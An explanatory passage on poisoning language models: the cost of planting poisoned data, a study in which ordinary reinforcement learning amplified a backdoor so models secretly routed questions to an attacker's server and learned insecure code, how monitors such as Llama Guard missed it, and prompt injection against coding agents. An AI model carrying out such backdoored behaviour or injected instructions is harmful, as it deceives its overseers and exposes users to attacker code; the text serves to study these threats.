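The best-known dollar figure is a 2023 estimate by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues that poisoning 0.01% of an image dataset would have cost $60. That money would have bought expired web domains that the dataset's image links still pointed to. At that rate, 250 items would cost 38 cents, but this is not a current price for text, because the estimate is old and leaves out the work of writing documents and getting them past a developer's filters.

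The same researchers argued that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. According to Souly and colleagues, that would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of training text, which is more than the 0.1% in the agent experiment.

Writing poisoned documents may cost more than placing them. The agent experiment used a commercial language model to write its documents. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, generating 100 million tokens would cost $1,500, while the 420,000 tokens in 250 documents would cost about $6. An attacker may also skip the open web and publish a poisoned dataset or trained model for others to download. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that both can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

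### When ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens the poison

Later training usually weakens the behaviour a poisoner has planted, or at best leaves it unchanged. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found a case where later training strengthens the backdoor, which reduces the work the attacker must do.

Researchers added a few poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data of two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. In these examples, the model forwards the user's question to a server that the attacker runs and uses the reply in its answer. After fine-tuning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time, too rarely for a routine check to detect. The researchers then trained both models by reinforcement learning on clean questions, with an uncorrupted reward for correct answers. After this training, the models called the server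 on 40% to 98% of questions like those in training, and on 13% to 30% of held-out questions of other kinds.

The reward increased the model's use of the server because the server gave correct answers. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives four answers. The one that uses the server is correct and scores 1, and the three unaided answers score 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the answer that used the server is 0.5 above it, while the unaided answers are on average 0.17 below it. Training then makes server calls slightly more common, so more of them appear in the next round and are reinforced again.

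A reward can't reinforce a behaviour that never occurs. Qwen3-8B produced 64 answers per training step, so a server-call rate of 0.2% amounts to about one call every eight steps. The model's measured rate stayed at zero for 144 steps, then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300. A second version, with a weaker dose of poison, showed no such rise in 600 steps.

Nine poisoned examples were enough to train Claude Haiku 4.5 to call the server only on prompts containing a trigger. Thirty were enough for Qwen3-8B, though the threshold was 40 to 45 in another test on that model. Without a trigger, Qwen3-8B needed about 3,000 to reach a similar level. Lai and colleagues suggest that an attack without a trigger has to overcome, on every prompt, the model's tendency to answer directly.

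Amplification lowers the number of poisoned records needed, but the attacker has to keep a server running throughout training and supply better answers than the model can. In the experiments, the server looked up answers in public datasets. If nearly all of the 64 answers at each step sent a request to the server, 300 steps would produce about 19,000 requests. The attack also fails if the training environment blocks outside connections. Lai and colleagues consider it hard in practice to get access to both the earlier training data and the network during reinforcement learning.

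In return, the attacker can teach the model more than the original poison contained. In one test, the server attached insecure code to its correct answers, and Qwen3-8B learned to copy both. In answers to held-out programming questions where the model didn't call the server, the share of insecure code rose from 6% to 72%, while an unpoisoned model stayed at 2%. The attacker could then shut the server down and the model would still write insecure code.

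Reinforcement learning strengthens a planted behaviour only if the behaviour earns extra reward, and it tends to remove behaviour that lowers the reward. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the success rate with the file-path trigger was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% after preference training and reinforcement learning, so the later stages barely changed it.

The attack is easy to mistake for good progress. In one run, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on training questions rose from 44% to 97% as its use of the server rose from 2% to 97%. The safety filter Llama Guard flagged 13 of 409 sampled answers, none of which involved the server. A language model asked to look for suspicious behaviour raised 22 alarms, of which one was right. Someone reading the transcripts specifically for unusual network requests would probably have found them.

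### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The usual attacks on a deployed language model, prompt injection and jailbreaks, are forms of evasion. They do not change its training or require access to training data. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or a file. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model provides something it was trained to refuse.

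Coding agents are exposed to attack because they read files written by strangers. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports a demonstration against Claude Code by Mozilla's 0DIN project. A code repository that appeared clean could lead to prompt injection, stolen credentials and a reverse shell, which is a connection that gives an outsider control of the machine. A single demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not how many attempts or how much money an attacker would typically need.

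Whether poisoning saves money depends more on the number of attempts per success than on the price of each attempt. Suppose a prompt injection costs 10 cents to place and works once in 50 attempts, so each success costs $5. The attacker could instead poison the pretraining text so that a short trigger works once in five attempts. The trigger must still reach the model through the same web page or file, at 10 cents per attempt, so each success costs 50 cents, a saving of $4.50. If the poison costs $1,500 to write and nothing to place in the pretraining text, the attacker breaks even after 334 successes. If the plain injection already works once in five attempts, poisoning saves nothing and the attacker never recovers the $1,500.

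The punctuation trigger in the agent experiment is of this kind, and on nearly nine out of ten tasks it failed in all 32 attempts. The victim's own request supplies the file-path trigger, however, so each attempt requires nothing more from the attacker, who doesn't even need to know when the agent is running. Models pretrained on clean text never produced the attacker's command in response to either trigger. This confirms that the poison caused the behaviour, but it doesn't test prompt injection, because neither trigger contained an instruction.

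The fine-tuning backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the model comply with harmful requests, as a successful jailbreak does. Planting the backdoor makes sense only if finding a jailbreak by trial and error would take more resources.

Prompt injection can also be part of a poisoning attack. In another of Lai and colleagues' tests, the server's replies included an instruction to copy an advertisement for a brand of 3D printer. Qwen3-8B followed it during training, and its rate of mentioning the brand on held-out questions rose from 7% to 68%. The attack failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which still sent its questions to the server but identified the instruction as an attempt to make it advertise and refused. Training a model to resist injected instructions can therefore also protect it from some poisoning.

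### Where the comparison with control tasks breaks down

False observations can't make the clean policy in the two-state problem move, but a language model that can type commands will type almost any command in response to some text. An attacker who wants a harmful command may only have to find that text, so poisoning adds less to what evasion can achieve than it does in the two-state problem. Poisoning can mainly help by making the behaviour more reliable and letting an ordinary phrase trigger it.

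Lost reward is also a poor measure of harm here. A poisoned robot in Hopper or Walker2d falls over and scores badly, but the model that learned to call the attacker's server scored better than before. Measured by lost reward, that attack would count as an improvement.

Contamination rates are a poor guide to how hard it is to plant a backdoor in a language model. They suit attacks that shift an average, where clean records dilute the false ones, but few clean records contain a backdoor's trigger. Poisoning 0.00016% of the data would barely change the average reward for a common action, yet it was enough to make a model with 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when the trigger appeared.

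The exact results on flipped labels resemble the reward attacks on small control problems, but they depend on the learner changing only the weights on fixed features. In a full neural network, the features also change during training, so the effect of a flip depends on what the model has learned so far. An attacker therefore cannot work out the smallest set of flips in advance from a fixed list of effects.
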